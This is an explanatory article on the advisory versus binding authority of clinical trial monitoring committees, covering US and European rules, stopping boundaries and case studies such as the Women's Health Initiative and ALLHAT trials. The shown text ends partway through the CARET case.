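# Advisory and binding authority of clinical trial monitoring committees

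## What a trial monitoring committee does and who acts on its advice

A clinical trial's monitoring committee is a small group of experts, independent of the people who run the trial, who review its results while it is under way and recommend whether it should continue, change or stop. Most committees consist of doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, and some add an ethicist or someone who can speak for patients. The most common names for these committees are data monitoring committee (DMC) and data and safety monitoring board (DSMB). The sponsor, meaning the company, agency or institution legally responsible for the trial, normally appoints and pays the members. The sponsor also decides what to do with their advice.

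In most trials, only the monitoring committee and the statistician who prepares its reports see unblinded data, which are results broken down by treatment group. The committee can advise the sponsor to stop a trial but cannot stop it itself, so the sponsor must decide, usually without having seen the results behind the advice.

US regulations require a committee only for emergency research on people who cannot give consent. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, strongly recommends one for any trial whose participants risk death or serious illness. According to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance for sponsors, some trials have had committees since the early 1960s, and drug companies began using them widely in the 1990s.

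### Randomised groups, blinding and interim analysis

In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get the new treatment and which get the comparison treatment, often a placebo. Chance tends to spread age, severity of illness and everything else evenly across the groups, so a large difference in outcomes suggests that the treatment caused it. Blinding protects this comparison by keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting what, so their hopes cannot influence what patients report or how doctors treat them. The sponsor must also stay blind to the comparison. If it knew its drug was failing against heart attacks but doing well against strokes, it could make strokes the trial's main outcome and nearly guarantee a success. For the same reason, FDA counts results as unblinded even when the groups are labelled only A and B.

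Someone still has to look at the comparison. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), which the 2024 draft guidance would replace, illustrates why with a trial of a diabetes drug. People with diabetes have more heart attacks than other people, so a doctor who sees one patient's heart attack cannot tell whether the drug caused it. An excess shows up only when someone compares the number of heart attacks in each group. Such a comparison, made before the trial is complete, is called an interim analysis.

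Looking has a statistical price. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk that a worthless treatment will appear effective by luck, and that figure holds for a single test at the end. If a committee tests the data several times and would stop at the first success, luck gets several chances. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, in *Monitoring Committees*, a textbook chapter, put the risk at about 8% with two looks and about 14% with five. Take 1,000 trials of drugs that do nothing. One test in each would produce about 50 false successes; five tests in each would produce about 140. (Five entirely separate tests would do worse still, with about 226, but each look at a trial takes in the data from the looks before it, so the tests overlap.)

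Repeated looks at the data raise the risk of a false positive, so trials use a stopping boundary, a threshold set in advance at which interim results count as grounds to stop. One design applies the same stricter standard at every look. With five looks, chance alone must have less than about a 1.6% probability of producing the result, which keeps the risk of a false positive over the whole trial at 5%. Another design requires overwhelming evidence at the first look and relaxes almost to the ordinary standard by the last. Boundaries for harm are usually looser than boundaries for benefit, since most people would accept less certainty before withdrawing a dangerous drug than before declaring a drug effective. A committee may also recommend stopping for futility, when the trial has become very unlikely to show the benefit it was designed to detect. Stopping for futility cannot produce a false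 positive, but it can lead to abandoning a treatment that works.

A boundary guides the committee without binding it. When results cross one, FDA expects members usually to recommend stopping but leaves them free not to, because a clear benefit on the main outcome may come with a safety problem that needs more data. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, agreed that boundaries are guidelines but argued that members should be ready to apply the boundary they accepted at the outset unless something has cast doubt on the balance of benefit and risk. On this view, a member who simply finds the effect too large to believe should have asked for a stricter boundary at the start. Committees have less freedom to recommend stopping for benefit before the results reach the boundary. If they do and the sponsor agrees, the 5% guarantee no longer holds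 and the findings may be hard to interpret.

### The path of one recommendation

Suppose that a planned interim analysis of a heart drug trial shows more deaths in the group taking the drug. The monitoring committee's charter, its written rules, already sets out much of what happens next. It specifies the schedule of meetings, who may attend which part, which members vote and how many make a quorum. Either the sponsor or the committee may draft the charter, but both should agree to it before anyone analyses unblinded data.

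DeMets, Califf and colleagues (2004), in *Issues in regulatory guidelines for data monitoring committees*, described three statistical jobs in a typical large company trial. One statistician helps design the trial and carries out the final analysis. A second, the independent statistician, is not a committee member but starts the process by preparing the interim results and presenting them to the committee. A third is a voting member of the committee and helps the other members interpret the results. Separating the first two jobs guards against leaks and bias. A statistician who knows the interim results cannot discuss changes to the trial without being influenced by them, and FDA warned that even a facial expression might give results away. However, an outsider may know the trial less thoroughly and make mistakes that an insider would not. For that reason, trials funded by the National Institutes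 of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, have often had one person do both jobs.

The committee meets in two parts. Representatives of the sponsor and the investigators may attend the open session, which covers recruitment, dropouts and data quality without comparing outcomes. They leave before the closed session, where the independent statistician shows the members the deaths in each group. The printed report may label the groups only A and B, in case someone mislays a copy, but FDA recommends that members also have the key. Members need to know which group is which to judge the results properly, because a worrying trend against a new drug can justify stopping the trial when the same trend against the standard treatment would not. They may also ask for further analyses or consider results from other trials.

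Members then have to agree on a recommendation. FDA distinguishes voting from nonvoting members in its 2024 draft. In the 2006 guidance it doesn't mention votes, but suggests that sponsors choose a chair who can move members towards consensus. Neither document specifies whether a recommendation needs a majority or a unanimous vote, so a divided committee has to rely on its charter. Committees most often recommend continuing the trial as designed. They can also advise stopping it, pausing enrolment until a doubt is resolved, or changing it, for example by lowering a dose, excluding patients at special risk or telling participants about a newly discovered danger.

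The monitoring committee should give the sponsor its recommendation in writing, ideally with a conversation as well, and include as little data as possible. One sentence is enough for a recommendation to continue. For a recommendation to stop, FDA asks for a clear rationale and only the data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. Sometimes the recommendation goes to a steering committee, the group of investigators, outside experts and usually sponsor representatives that runs the trial. The sponsor may delegate decisions to this group.

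That minimum makes it hard for the sponsor to reject the advice for a good reason, because it would need to weigh the same numbers as the committee. Once the sponsor has seen those numbers, any change it makes to the trial can be suspected of being guided by the results. Looking does little harm if the sponsor accepts advice to stop, since the trial is ending. But if the sponsor is inclined to continue, looking damages the trial, and continuing without looking means overruling people who know more than it does. Departing from the committee's recommendation in this way is called an override.

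If the advice is based on safety, the sponsor must also investigate whether the finding is reportable. If it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused an unexpected excess of serious events, it must report the finding to FDA and the trial's investigators. FDA recommends, but does not require, that sponsors pass on all safety recommendations, including those based on less serious events. Institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve research on people, are also told of the recommendation. They must approve a change to the protocol before it takes effect, unless participants face an immediate hazard. DeMets and colleagues described a stricter practice for NIH-funded trials, in which every review board receives the committee's recommendations after every meeting.

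These duties apply when there is evidence of harm, and overriding the committee does not in itself trigger them. If a sponsor continues a trial after its committee advises stopping for futility, there may be no serious adverse event involved, and FDA does not ask the sponsor in either document to report that it declined the advice. FDA can ask for the committee's records, but usually does so after the trial is complete.

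### The 1967 Greenberg Report

The advisory role took shape at the National Heart Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health. In 1965 the institute began enrolling patients in the Coronary Drug Project, which compared five drugs that alter blood fats with a placebo in 8,341 heart attack survivors at 53 clinics. The institute was unsure how best to organise and oversee such a trial, and in 1967 it commissioned a report from a committee chaired by Bernard Greenberg.

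Greenberg's committee considered it "almost essential" to have a board of senior scientists who were experts in the field but contributed no patients to the trial. It also wanted a mechanism for ending trials early, which might be needed if the data answered the question sooner than expected, the trial proved unable to achieve its aims, or scientific advances made it superfluous. In a passage that DeMets and colleagues reproduce, the report said that if the institute had to end a trial, it must do so "only with the advice and on the recommendation of consultants".

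That condition barred the institute from ending a trial early without the consultants' advice, however poor the prospects looked to its staff. It did not oblige the institute to stop when the consultants told it to. It therefore restrained a funder only if the funder wanted to stop, whereas most people now have nearly the opposite worry about a drug company and its monitoring committee.

Investigators in the Coronary Drug Project saw the accumulating outcomes until April 1968, when the project's Policy Board recommended that a new Safety Monitoring Committee review the data instead. That committee reported to the Policy Board, which advised the institute. Its first members were staff of the institute and of the centre that handled the data, the chair of the steering committee, the director of the laboratory that read the electrocardiograms, and one outside statistician. Other outside experts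 joined later, and the institute eventually merged the two bodies into a single external committee, a model that other NIH institutes adopted with variations. Drug companies later adopted the use of external experts, confidential data and recommendations to a sponsor, but not the condition that the sponsor must have such a recommendation before it stops a trial.

### Who decides under the present rules

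FDA's 2006 guidance states that "in almost all cases, a DMC is advisory to the sponsor", which then decides whether to accept advice to discontinue a trial. It adds that FDA will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make. The 2024 draft takes the same position in firmer wording. It says the final decision on whether to discontinue is the sponsor's, and it omits both the phrase "in almost all cases" and the remark about FDA rarely telling sponsors what to decide. In July 2026 FDA still listed the draft as neither final nor in effect, and no final version appears to have followed, so the 2006 document remains the agency's standing guidance.

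Both documents are recommendations with no legal force. The sponsor's authority comes from regulations that define a sponsor as the party that takes responsibility for a trial. A sponsor could presumably promise in a charter to follow its committee's advice, and the qualifier in the 2006 text seems to allow for such exceptions, but the sponsor would still answer to FDA for the trial. Neither text contains anything like the Greenberg condition. In the closest passage, FDA strongly urges sponsors to consult the agency before ending early a trial set up to investigate a safety concern, but does not mention the committee.

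The international standard for good clinical practice also gives the committee an advisory role. The standard, E6(R3), was revised by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common rules for trials. It defines the committee's task as recommending to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial. ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, a glossary entry from a professional association, reproduces this definition. The main part of the standard has applied in the European Union since 23 July 2025, and a second annex follows on 15 January 2027, according to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

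The European guideline, EMEA (2005), describes a monitoring committee as a group of independent experts from outside the study who assess its progress, its safety data and, where necessary, its main measures of benefit. It distinguishes these committees from ethics committees, which are mandatory for every trial in human subjects. *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020), from the same agency, now abbreviated EMA, addresses the sponsor's responsibility for acting on a committee's advice. Mezher (2020), in *EMA offers new Q&A on data monitoring committees*, reported that recommendations do not bind the sponsor, but that a sponsor should justify and document any case in which it does not follow them. This requirement applies whatever the grounds for the advice and, though modest, goes further than FDA's.

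In publicly funded British trials, the monitoring committee commonly advises a trial steering committee instead of advising the sponsor directly. The steering committee typically has an independent chair and other independent members alongside the lead investigators. It decides what should happen to the trial or recommends a course of action to the funder and sponsor, while the sponsor keeps its legal responsibility. The American steering committee that FDA describes may also receive the advice, but it usually includes the sponsor's representatives, and FDA does not ask for an independent chair. In the British arrangement, therefore, the people who first respond to the advice have less at stake in the product. However, the steering committee, like the sponsor, should be blind to the comparison between groups, so it must still judge the advice without that evidence.

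### Three kinds of authority

A monitoring committee's authority can mean the power to stop a trial, the power to keep it running, or the power to be heard before anyone else decides. Different parties hold these powers, and an argument for giving a committee one of them may not support giving it another.

The sponsor can stop a trial, and a few other bodies can do so within limits. FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays or suspends a trial, and an institutional review board can withdraw its approval for the sites it oversees. The monitoring committee ordinarily has no such power, although it is the only one of these bodies that routinely sees the interim comparison of treatment groups on which a decision to stop for harm would rest. Review boards generally see only blinded data, and FDA staff generally do not see unblinded interim results while a trial runs.

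Nobody outside the sponsor has much power to keep a trial running. One order is enough to stop a trial, but continuing it takes money, a supply of the drug and staff at every clinic, all of which the sponsor provides or arranges. The sponsor may close a trial even if the committee believes it is safe and close to an answer. The Greenberg condition came nearest to giving advisers the power to keep a trial running, since the institute could not end a trial early unless they recommended it. The same rule today would prevent a company from abandoning a trial for commercial reasons without its committee's agreement. It would not help a committee if the company rejected its advice to stop a trial.

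The power that committees generally do have is to be heard first, mostly because of confidentiality. While nobody else has seen the comparison between treatment groups, nobody else can argue from it, so the sponsor has a practical reason to wait for the committee's advice, although FDA's texts do not require it to. This power weakens if the sponsor takes part in the committee's deliberations. Ellenberg reported that the successor to the National Heart Institute at times pressed a committee over the direction of its recommendations and that, by the institute's own account in 2009, it worked with committees whose advice it disliked to develop versions it would accept. Outside experts who depend on NIH grants may be slow to insist on their original advice. By 2012 the institute had changed its policy to let committees meet without its staff, and another NIH institute, which funds research on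 infectious diseases, had excluded staff scientifically involved in a study from its interim monitoring.

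## The Women's Health Initiative estrogen trial: the committee split and the government stopped the trial

The committee that the heart institute pressed was monitoring the Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme on the health of postmenopausal women. Ellenberg relied on the committee's own account, which Wittes and colleagues published in 2007. According to that account, the institute's representatives saw the interim results, took part fully in the sessions and insisted on being present whenever members discussed recommendations. The institute, by then called the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), sponsored the programme. It had no product to sell, although the drug company Wyeth supplied the estrogen. Unlike most companies, the institute could see the data before acting on the committee's advice.

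### Two trials and a two-part test for harm

Observational studies, which follow people who have chosen whether to take a drug, had suggested that women on estrogen had 30% to 50% fewer coronary events. Women who choose hormones may already be healthier, so the Women's Health Initiative ran two randomised trials in mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79. One compared estrogen with a placebo in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus). It began in 1993 and was due to run into 2005. The other compared estrogen plus progestin with a placebo in 16,608 women who still had a uterus and needed the progestin to prevent estrogen from causing cancer of the uterine lining. Both trials were designed mainly to test whether hormones prevented coronary heart disease, and breast cancer was the main safety worry.

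It was hard to say in advance what would justify stopping the trial, because hormones might well prevent one disease and cause another. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the committee prepared. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues were the programme's unblinded statisticians and NHLBI staff, so their account comes from the sponsor's side. Statisticians wrote out imaginary interim results, and each committee member said whether they would stop the trial or continue it, or that they could not decide. The answers shaped a plan that the committee approved in early 1998.

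Under the plan, the committee would consider stopping the trial for harm if one disease crossed its own stopping boundary and a "global index" also indicated harm. The index counted the first serious event each woman had from a list of conditions. The plan expressed both measures as Z-scores, which compare the difference between the groups with the difference that chance alone typically produces. Negative scores meant that women on hormones were doing worse. The index needed only to fall below −1.0, which would happen by chance about one time in six. The boundaries for single diseases were much stricter. They were stricter for stroke than for breast cancer because breast cancer had its own 10% allowance for false alarms, while stroke shared one with the other monitored conditions.

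By 2000, rates of heart disease, strokes and blood clots were higher on hormones than on placebo in both trials, and the global index had fallen below its boundary, but no single disease had crossed its own. The committee recommended in 2000 and again in 2001 that participants be told about the risks. *Early end for HRT clinical trial* (2002), a news item from Fred Hutch, which coordinated the programme, reports that the investigators complied both times and that the committee advised continuing because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. The letters sent to participants contained no figures.

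### The combined trial: advice and decision agreed

In April 2002 a routine analysis of the estrogen-plus-progestin trial put the breast cancer score at −3.19, beyond its boundary of −2.32. The global index was −1.62. The committee's next meeting was about eight weeks away. The statisticians told NHLBI's project officer, and together they drew up plans for stopping the trial. They ran an extra analysis on newer data to check whether the result was due to chance. The breast cancer score moved to −2.92 but stayed beyond the boundary.

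The committee met on 31 May and unanimously recommended stopping. NHLBI's director attended and accepted the advice. The investigators submitted a paper on 5 June, and in July NHLBI announced the result while the programme wrote to all 27,000 women in the two trials. Because the plan's conditions had been met, every member was in favour and the sponsor was already preparing to stop, the episode does not show whose view would have prevailed in a disagreement.

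### The estrogen trial: November 2003 to March 2004

After the combined trial ended, the committee advised continuing the estrogen-alone trial, where risks and benefits looked about even. The committee kept to that advice until November 2003, when members reviewed data up to the end of August. In those data, 144 women on estrogen had had strokes, compared with 106 on placebo. The score for stroke was −2.54, close to its boundary of −2.79. The global index counted 623 affected women in each group, because fewer women on estrogen had broken a hip or developed breast cancer.

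The members still disagreed after an unplanned analysis of data to the end of November and further discussion in December. According to NHLBI's *NIH Asks Participants in Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Study to Stop Study* (2004), some members wanted to stop the pills, while others wanted to continue, provided that a letter clearly told participants about the stroke risk and the other findings.

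It is unclear how evenly the committee divided. NHLBI called it "split", and Anderson and colleagues wrote that it could not reach a consensus, but neither gave a vote count. Either description would fit a tie or a couple of firm dissenters. The Women's Health Initiative's *Important Notice About Your Study Pills* (2004), the letter sent to participants, presented the two positions as a single recommendation to do one or the other, so the agency appeared to be choosing between options its advisers had offered.

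NHLBI then set up a separate committee to review the results, as it had done in ALLHAT, a trial of blood pressure drugs. Anderson and colleagues did not name its members or report what they advised. The announcement and the letter to participants did not mention this committee. NIH, NHLBI's parent agency, decided on 2 February 2004 to stop the pills. Fox reported in a Reuters story, *NIH stops estrogen-only arm of Women's Health Initiative trial*, that some advisers had disagreed and that the decision came "at the top level" of NIH. Participants learned of the decision on 1 March and the public on 2 March.

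NIH stopped the trial mainly because it considered an increased risk of stroke unacceptable in healthy women who had volunteered for a prevention study, especially when estrogen was not preventing heart disease. It also judged that another year would probably not change the results. NIH's *Questions and Answers About the Estrogen-Alone Study* reports 44 strokes a year for every 10,000 women on estrogen and 32 for every 10,000 on placebo, an excess of 12.

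A loss of statistical power may also have been a reason to stop the trial. Speroff (2004), in *More from the Women's Health Initiative*, repeated a rumour among academics that publicity had led so many women to stop taking their pills that the trial no longer had enough power to justify continuing. The Women's Health Initiative Steering Committee (2004), in *Effects of Conjugated Equine Estrogen in Postmenopausal Women With Hysterectomy*, supports only part of this. By the end, 53.8% of participants had stopped taking their pills, which dilutes any effect the trial could detect. But the dropout rate had been stable since the first year, even after the combined trial closed, so publicity does not seem to be the cause.

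### The results and the boundaries

The table compares the figures the committee reviewed in November 2003, published by Anderson and colleagues, with the final figures in the steering committee's report. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a ratio above 1 means a higher rate of events on estrogen. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

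| Outcome | Hazard ratio, data to August 2003 | Z-score | Boundary for harm | Final hazard ratio, data to February 2004 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 1.41 | −2.54 | −2.79 | 1.39 (1.10 to 1.77) |
| Coronary heart disease | 1.01 | +0.39 | −2.79 | 0.91 (0.75 to 1.12) |
| Breast cancer | 0.75 | +1.87 | −2.03 | 0.77 (0.59 to 1.01) |
| Hip fracture | 0.52 | +2.74 | −2.79 | 0.61 (0.41 to 0.91) |
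| Global index | 1.02 | −0.22 | −1.00 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.12) |

(The scores for heart disease and its hazard ratio point in slightly different directions because the planned statistic gave little weight to events in the first years, when the designers expected hormones to have no effect yet.)

No disease had crossed its boundary when the committee split or when NIH decided to stop the trial. Stroke crossed only in the final data, which ran to the end of February 2004. Its score was −2.72, against a boundary that had moved to −2.69 for the next planned look. Even that would not have met the plan's test for harm, because the global index was still far from −1.0. NIH therefore stopped the trial on a judgement that the plan permitted but did not require.

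### Whether NIH chose well

The best argument for stopping is that there was little to gain by continuing. At the rates the trial found, another year of estrogen would have caused roughly six extra strokes and prevented three broken hips among the about 5,000 women still alive in the estrogen group. It would have added one year of data to nearly seven, with more than half the women off their pills. The steering committee reported that NIH saw little chance of demonstrating either protection against heart disease or a breast cancer risk in the time remaining.

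The evidence of increased stroke risk was also stronger than its position just short of the boundary suggests. The hazard ratio for stroke was 1.41 in the estrogen trial in November 2003, the same as in the combined trial's last routine analysis. The boundary guarded against false alarms within a single trial and did not account for matching results in another. Although the combined treatment also included progestin, chance is a poor explanation for two such similar increases.

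However, the committee had agreed in advance on what would count as harm, and the results did not meet that standard. Ellenberg's argument for keeping to agreed criteria supports the members who wanted to continue. Deaths were almost equal, with 291 on estrogen and 289 on placebo. After the steering committee adjusted for repeated looks at the data and the number of diseases monitored, the confidence interval for stroke widened to 0.97–1.99, which includes no effect.

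Some benefits also looked possible. An apparent reduction in breast cancer narrowly missed statistical significance, and among women aged 50 to 59 the hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.56, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.03. Part of the committee held that a clear letter explaining all this would let participants weigh the stroke risk for themselves. The programme had already written to participants twice about the same kind of risk.

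One more year probably would not have answered these questions, though. Only 45 women in their fifties had developed heart disease in nearly seven years, so another year would have added six or seven cases. The breast cancer question is less clear, because the trial was recording about 32 cases a year, and another year of the same trend might have pushed the result just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the original design also relied on five years of follow-up after the women stopped taking the pills to settle that question, and NIH kept that follow-up.

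The follow-up eventually gave a clearer answer. *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, a review, reports that after 11.8 years women who had taken estrogen had fewer breast cancers (hazard ratio 0.77, interval 0.62 to 0.95) and fewer deaths from breast cancer (0.37, interval 0.13 to 0.91). However, another review, *Updates in Hormone Replacement Therapy for Survivors of Gynecologic Cancers*, reports that data presented in 2024 showed more ovarian cancer and more deaths from it among women who had taken estrogen alone. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* still found more strokes during the treatment period (hazard ratio 1.35, interval 1.07 to 1.70).

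Running the trial for its final year would not have fixed two weaknesses. The first concerns age, which researchers now think matters more than the 2004 reports could establish. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* describes the "timing hypothesis", that women who start hormones near the menopause may face different risks from those who start long after it, as most participants did. The second is that the trial provides little evidence about long-term use. Half the women took their pills reliably for no more than 3.5 years, and an editorial quoted in MDedge's *WHI at 10* concluded that the results do not address longer treatment.

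NIH's decision was therefore reasonable, although its stated reason was incomplete. The excess of strokes had been visible since 2000, and NIH had tolerated it in the estrogen trial for about 20 months after stopping the combined one. The main change by 2004 was that much less remained to be learned in return for the risk. NIH did not treat the matter as urgent, since it waited four weeks after the decision to send the letters, a delay that probably caused less than one extra stroke. Its handling of the advice is harder to defend, because without a vote count or any account of what the second group of advisers recommended, outsiders cannot tell whether NIH broke a tie, sided with a majority or overruled one.

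### What a binding rule would have required

Even if NHLBI had promised to follow the committee's recommendation, it would not have known what to do in December 2003, because the committee was split. A binding rule also needs a rule for disagreement among members, and the choice of that rule would have determined whether the trial continued.

A rule requiring the committee to agree before stopping a trial would have kept women on the pills into 2005 unless someone changed their mind. A rule requiring it to agree before continuing would have stopped the pills in December, two months before NIH acted. A majority vote would have settled the matter unless there was a tie, but nobody outside the committee can say which way the vote would have gone. One member might have decided what happened to more than 10,000 women, and the sponsor would have had to carry out a decision that nearly half its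 experts opposed. A binding statistical plan would have kept the trial going because the data never met the plan's test for harm.

The Greenberg condition, that this same institute should end a trial early only if its consultants recommended it, does not settle the case either, because it is unclear whether a divided committee's views count as a recommendation. Some of the consultants had recommended ending this trial, and the letter to participants described stopping as one of two courses the committee had recommended.

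A weaker rule would oblige the sponsor to choose a course that at least some members support. NIH's decision would have met this rule, but continuing without a new letter would have broken it. The rule would have had more effect in Britain, where the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder, was paying for a similar hormone trial called WISDOM. According to *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)*, the investigators argued for continuing after the American combined trial stopped, and both the steering and monitoring committees supported them. The MRC weighed their case against the published evidence from other trials and closed WISDOM in October 2002. It paid for closing visits and some statistical help, but key staff found other jobs before anyone could code and analyse the data. The main papers came out after long delays.

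## The ALLHAT blood pressure trial: a second panel reviewed the advice

Four years before it stopped the estrogen trial, NHLBI faced another divided committee, in a trial of blood pressure drugs called ALLHAT (the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial). It turned to a second panel there too, and this time we know what kind of experts sat on the panel, what they concluded and when. Barry Davis and Jeffrey Cutler wrote the ALLHAT case study in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006), a collection of 29 case studies by people involved in the trials they describe. Cutler was NHLBI's project officer for the trial, so the account comes partly from the sponsor's side.

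### Four drugs and one main outcome

Older trials had shown that blood pressure drugs prevented about as many strokes as expected but fewer heart attacks than expected, possibly because diuretics, which make the body shed salt and water, can also raise blood sugar and cholesterol. ALLHAT tested whether newer drugs without these side effects would prevent more heart disease. Between February 1994 and January 1998 it enrolled 42,448 people aged 55 or over who had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor, such as diabetes or smoking. The trial randomly assigned each person to chlorthalidone, a cheap diuretic, or to one of three newer drugs: amlodipine, lisinopril or doxazosin, which Pfizer sold as Cardura. All four came in identical capsules. The diuretic group was the largest because it served as the comparison for each of the others.

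The main outcome was a non-fatal heart attack or death from coronary heart disease. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, counted only as part of a secondary outcome called combined cardiovascular disease, which also included stroke, angina and several other conditions.

NHLBI's director appointed a monitoring committee of six physicians, an epidemiologist and a biostatistician. The monitoring plan set stopping boundaries for the main outcome but had no formal rule for any secondary outcome, including heart failure. The committee judged futility using conditional power, the probability that a trial will reach a statistically significant result by its planned end, given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining data.

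### The results that divided the committee

The table shows the comparison the committee considered in January 2000, when about 60% of the expected heart disease events had been recorded. The confidence intervals come from the trial's published report, *Major Cardiovascular Events in Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Doxazosin vs Chlorthalidone* (2000), where the hazard ratios appear as relative risks.

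| Outcome | Four-year rate, chlorthalidone | Four-year rate, doxazosin | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome (coronary death or heart attack) | 6.3% | 6.3% | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.17) |
| Death from any cause | 9.1% | 9.6% | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.15) |
| Stroke | 3.6% | 4.2% | 1.19 (1.01 to 1.40) |
| Combined cardiovascular disease | 21.8% | 25.5% | 1.25 (1.17 to 1.33) |
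| Heart failure | 4.5% | 8.1% | 2.04 (1.79 to 2.32) |

The two drugs did equally well on the main outcome. Even if doxazosin had cut heart disease by 16% from then on, as the designers had hoped, the chance of a significant benefit by 2002 was only 1% or 2%. But heart failure was twice as common on doxazosin. The Z-score for that difference was 10.95, far above the boundary of 3.24 that applied to the main outcome at that point. Chance could not explain a difference that large, so the dispute was over whether the diagnoses were reliable and how much a secondary outcome should count.

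### From the first warning to the decision

The committee had noticed the excess of heart failure in July 1999. Heart failure can be hard to diagnose, so members asked for further analyses before their next meeting. A subcommittee picked 50 hospital cases at random and found enough information to check 39. According to Davis and Cutler, the subcommittee agreed with the clinic's diagnosis in 90% of cases in each group. The trial's report gives a lower figure, 20 out of 24, but also shows no difference between the groups. Patients diagnosed with heart failure died at similar rates in both groups, 19% within two years on chlorthalidone and 22% on doxazosin, which suggests that the extra cases on doxazosin were not mild or mistaken.

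Several months before the January meeting, staff at NHLBI, the trial's sponsor, discussed the trends with the coordinating centre and the chair of the steering committee, and together they drew up a timetable for closing the doxazosin group. By the time of the meeting, they had drafted letters to investigators and participants and a short paper on the results.

On 6 January 2000 the committee voted unanimously to continue amlodipine and lisinopril but was "closely split" over doxazosin. Davis and Cutler don't report the count or which side had more votes. Members who wanted to continue still doubted the heart failure diagnoses and suspected a bias in favour of chlorthalidone. Such a bias is plausible, because diuretics like chlorthalidone relieve the swelling and breathlessness that doctors use to recognise heart failure. These members were also generally reluctant to stop a treatment group,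 and they thought late reports of heart attacks might mean a benefit was more likely than it looked.

With the agreement of the committee's chair, NHLBI convened a special review committee and asked it for a consensus recommendation. Its members were a biostatistician and two physicians experienced in running and monitoring heart trials, one of them an expert in heart failure. They met on 21 January, 15 days after the split vote, and judged the diagnoses accurate and unbiased, although they would have liked an analysis limited to the best-documented cases, such as those confirmed by chest X-ray. Because deaths were not affected, they thought continuing would have been acceptable if there had been a reasonable chance of finding a benefit. There was almost none, so they considered the risk of a condition as serious as heart failure unjustified. On 24 January, the director accepted their recommendation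 to stop.

Announcing the decision took longer than making it. The steering committee heard on 3 February, the clinics on 15 February and the public on 8 March. NHLBI's *Clinical Alert* attributed the decision to "an independent data review by an advisory committee" and did not mention that the first committee had split.

### Whether the panel judged correctly

Later work supports the panel on the heart failure diagnoses, which some people continued to doubt. *The Antihypertensive and Lipid Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT)* (2007) checked the reported cases against source documents. Reviewers largely agreed with the clinics, and the hazard ratio for doxazosin stayed between 1.7 and 1.8 under three sets of criteria. The check could confirm reported cases but could not find any that a diuretic had hidden, so it addresses only part of the doubters' objection.

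It is less certain whether doxazosin caused heart failure or merely failed to prevent it, because ALLHAT had no placebo group. Cutler told the public in 2000 that NHLBI could not conclude that the drug was harmful, only that it worked less well than the diuretic. Curt Furberg, the steering committee's chair, also described it as less effective, and ten times more expensive, in Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center's *Study Stopped Early* (2000). Six years later Furberg and the other editors of the case studies wrote that the doubled risk suggested a harmful effect. They reasoned that blood pressure differed only slightly between the groups, and the trial's report had estimated that this difference could explain a 10% to 20% increase in heart failure but not a doubling. The panel did not need to settle the question, because participants on doxazosin were worse off than they would have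 been on a cheaper drug, and there was almost no prospect of the trial showing that doxazosin was better at anything it was designed to test.

### The Coronary Drug Project: overturned the next day

In the Coronary Drug Project, the monitoring committee reported to the Policy Board. All five of the board's voting members were independent of the trial, unlike some of the committee's. The board could affirm or overturn the committee's recommendations before they went to the institute.

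On 13 May 1970 the committee considered the men taking high-dose estrogen, one of the five drugs. Among those who had already had several heart attacks, or one with complications, 13.9% had died on estrogen against 8.5% on placebo, and the committee voted 10 to 1, with two abstentions, to stop their treatment. Among men at lower risk, 5.1% had died on estrogen against 6.1% on placebo, and the committee voted 7 to 5, with one abstention, against stopping treatment for them. The Policy Board met the next day, accepted the first decision and overturned the second, so estrogen was to be stopped for the lower-risk men too. In that group, 6.7% of the men on estrogen had had non-fatal heart attacks, against 2.9% on placebo, and blood clots were also more common on estrogen.

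The board was probably right. Paul Canner, who wrote the chapter on the trial, explained that the committee had trusted the split by risk group because the trial had used the same groups when assigning treatments. A year later, when reviewing a thyroid hormone called dextrothyroxine, members concluded that using the groups to assign treatments was not the same as predicting that a drug would work differently in them. They also saw how quickly an apparent benefit in a subgroup could disappear. Lower-risk men had been dying less often on dextrothyroxine than on placebo, but over the next ten months the rates were almost identical. The committee voted 7 to 6 to stop the drug in those men as well, and the board affirmed the decision.

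However, the board formally examined the data only when the committee recommended a change of treatment. It could reverse the vote on lower-risk men because the committee had recommended stopping estrogen in the others. If the committee had voted to leave everyone on estrogen, nothing in the procedure would have prompted the board to examine the data.

### CARET: the panel came after the committee had agreed

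CARET, the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, tested whether daily beta-carotene and vitamin A could prevent lung cancer in 18,314 smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) funded it. In April 1994 the CARET investigators learned that a Finnish trial of beta-carotene in smokers had found an increase in lung cancer. The monitoring committee brought forward its first interim analysis, and in August it found an excess of lung cancer in CARET too, although it had not crossed the stopping boundary.

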